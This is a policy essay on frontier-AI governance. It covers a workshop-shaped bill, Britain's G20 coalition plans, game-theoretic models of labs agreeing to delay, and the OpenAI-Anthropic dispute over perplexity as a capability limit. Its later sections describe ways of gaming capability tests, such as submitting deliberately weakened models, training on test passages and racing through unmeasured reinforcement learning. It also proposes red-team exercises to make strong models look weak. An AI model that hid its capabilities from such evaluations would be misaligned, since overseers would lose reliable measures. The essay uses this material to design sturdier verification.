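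Fathom held its 2025 workshops in January, weeks before McNerney introduced the bill. Legislators and lawyers seldom produce such a scheme in a few weeks, so most of the work probably predates the workshops. The idea dates back to at least 2019, when Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set safety goals for AI and license private regulators to compete at meeting them.

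Guests at Ashby may still have helped the bill. A senator's adviser who had heard an insurer and a lab engineer discuss verification might have written a better clause on liability, and a sceptical company that might have opposed the bill might have decided not to. In either case, foresight would have helped the policy advance, and Fathom could fairly take some credit. But it would be less fair to present the bill as a product of the guests' deliberation if Fathom had the proposal before they arrived.

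A convenor with a favoured policy can avoid the confusion by publishing it before the meeting, along with the strongest criticism it has received. Afterwards, the convenor could publish the old and new versions side by side. Fathom's guests might, for example, have objected that a verifier paid by developers would be tempted to approve too much, a problem that credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. If the next draft had the state assign verifiers instead, readers would know that the workshop had changed the policy.

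### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The National reports that the government wants to use it to form a "regulatory coalition of the willing" on AI, and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, will outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026. The Dumfries House Principles came out in the same month as The National's article, also in Britain, with support from the companies that such an agreement would cover. It would be natural to assume that the Principles are a draft of that agreement.

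The principles are not designed to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National. They could still influence the British plan informally, since the AI minister attended the September meeting in Scotland and anyone in government can read the text. Similar language in the plan would be weak evidence of that influence. Burnham said in December that "humans need to remain in control", but the same idea appears in the Pro-Human AI Declaration and nearly every other document on the subject. Stronger evidence would be a British draft that included an unusual clause from the principles, such as the one under which a ceremonial sign-off does not count as a human decision.

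The G20 would be a sensible place to negotiate the red lines on biological weapons and self-replicating AI, because the principles leave those red lines to international agreement and both the United States and China are members. A coalition of the willing could go ahead without either country. Britain has far less computing power and far fewer developers than either, so a coalition without them would mostly regulate models developed outside its member countries. It could still have influence if its members made testing a condition of selling AI in their markets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly recommend that other governments build the foundations of an agreement that the leading powers could join later.

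### Why a vision does not bind rivals

Havas and colleagues describe a "translation problem" in foresight that relies on broad participation, because separate organisations still have to turn the group's shared vision into their own decisions. The problem is worse among competing developers, since the right decision for each depends on what the others do. A lab might agree to delay a dangerous model if its rivals did the same, but refuse to delay it alone.

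Some hypothetical numbers show when a shared vision would be enough. Two labs each decide whether to delay. Each values a joint delay at 4 and a race at 2. A lab that delays alone gets 0, because it loses its customers and the dangerous model gets built anyway. A lab that races while the other delays gets 3, which is less than 4 because racing is risky. If a lab thinks the other will delay with probability q, delaying is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Delaying is better when

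4q > q + 2, or q > 2/3.

Both labs want the same outcome here, and only doubt about each other prevents it. A workshop that raised each lab's confidence in the other from 50 to 70 per cent could lead both to delay rather than race, without any enforcement. Havas and colleagues describe this effect when they write that foresight can align expectations and so create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The more rivals a lab has, the more confident it must be that each will join a delay. If the delay only works when every lab joins, and each rival decides independently, a lab with two rivals needs to be about 82 per cent sure that each will join, and a lab with four rivals needs to be about 90 per cent sure.

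If racing while the other lab delays is worth 5, because the winner would dominate the market, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does. Both labs may sincerely prefer a joint delay to a race, say so at a workshop, and still race. More trust would not solve this, because a lab would gain by racing even if it were certain that its rival would delay.

Measurement can change that. Suppose each lab promises to delay as long as the other does, and an outside test detects secret racing with probability d, early enough for the other lab to resume. Cheating is then worth 5 if it goes unnoticed and 2 if it does not, or 5 − 3d on average. Keeping the promise is worth 4, so it pays to keep it if d is greater than 1/3. The test does not have to be perfect, but it also has to avoid accusing the innocent. If it wrongly accuses an honest lab with probability f and the delay collapses, honesty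 is worth only 4 − 2f, and the condition becomes

d > (1 + 2f)/3.

The test must catch at least 40 per cent of cheats at f = 0.1 and 60 per cent at f = 0.4. Real labs deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a cheat later, which makes agreement easier than it is here, but a lead that a rival could never close would make it harder.

An agreement can also set conditions so that no party is bound alone. The Paris climate agreement took effect only once at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55 per cent of emissions, had joined. But a demanding condition can keep an agreement from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it never have. An agreement on frontier AI that required every capable lab to sign would let any one of them block it, but requiring only the four largest to sign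 would leave room for a fifth to catch up while they waited.

A workshop could draft a lab's promise to delay if three named rivals do, for as long as a reviewer confirms every month that the rivals are still delaying. Because of competition law, a government would probably have to adopt the promise as a rule.

### The dispute over capability limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal goes well beyond "prudence at the frontier" because companies can measure a limit.

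Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For three pieces with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely pieces. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive for an agreement because it takes little computation, gives a number instead of a judgement, and tends to fall steadily as developers train larger models on more text.

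Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program, rather than for predicting text.

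The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious. A lab could stop at the agreed perplexity and spend the rest of its computing power rewarding the model for breaking into networks. The model might become far more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same or got worse. Labs could formally comply with the agreement and still race in the part of training that nobody measured. In the two-lab example, the test would have a low d for the cheating that matters most.

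Even honest labs could get perplexity figures that are hard to compare, because models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 600 bits. If one splits the passage into 250 pieces and the other into 200, their perplexities are 2^(600/250), or about 5.3, and 2^(600/200), or 8. Labs can fix this by dividing the total uncertainty by the number of characters instead. It is harder to stop a lab from submitting a deliberately weakened model or training on the test passages, so an outside tester would need secret texts and access to the model the company uses.

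Kaplan's and Pachocki's employers both have an interest in which measure the labs choose, since any limit will hurt some training methods more than others. That is a reason to test the objections, but it does not make them wrong. Publishing Anthropic's figures was more useful than another statement of support for safety, because OpenAI can now compare them with its own. However, neither company's rivals can be sure of the numbers until someone independent repeats the measurements.

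Using several measures would probably work better than using perplexity alone. Suppose one test catches 40 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest labs, which leaves a lab in the two-lab example indifferent between cheating and keeping its promise. Adding an independent test of the same quality, and treating a failure on either as a breach, would catch 64 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuse 19 per cent of honest labs. At that rate of false accusations, a lab does better by keeping its promise if the tests catch more than 46 per cent of cheats, which they do. Tests of long software tasks or hacking skill could fill the gap that Kaplan identified, if they do not all fail for the same reason.

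The two companies exchanged these proposals in public, without a workshop, but an exercise could now test them. A convenor could give a team of engineers two weeks to make a strong model look weak on each proposed measure, while a second team, which did not know the method, tried to catch them. Repeating this with several models would produce rough values for d and f, and the labs could then see which limits were worth signing.
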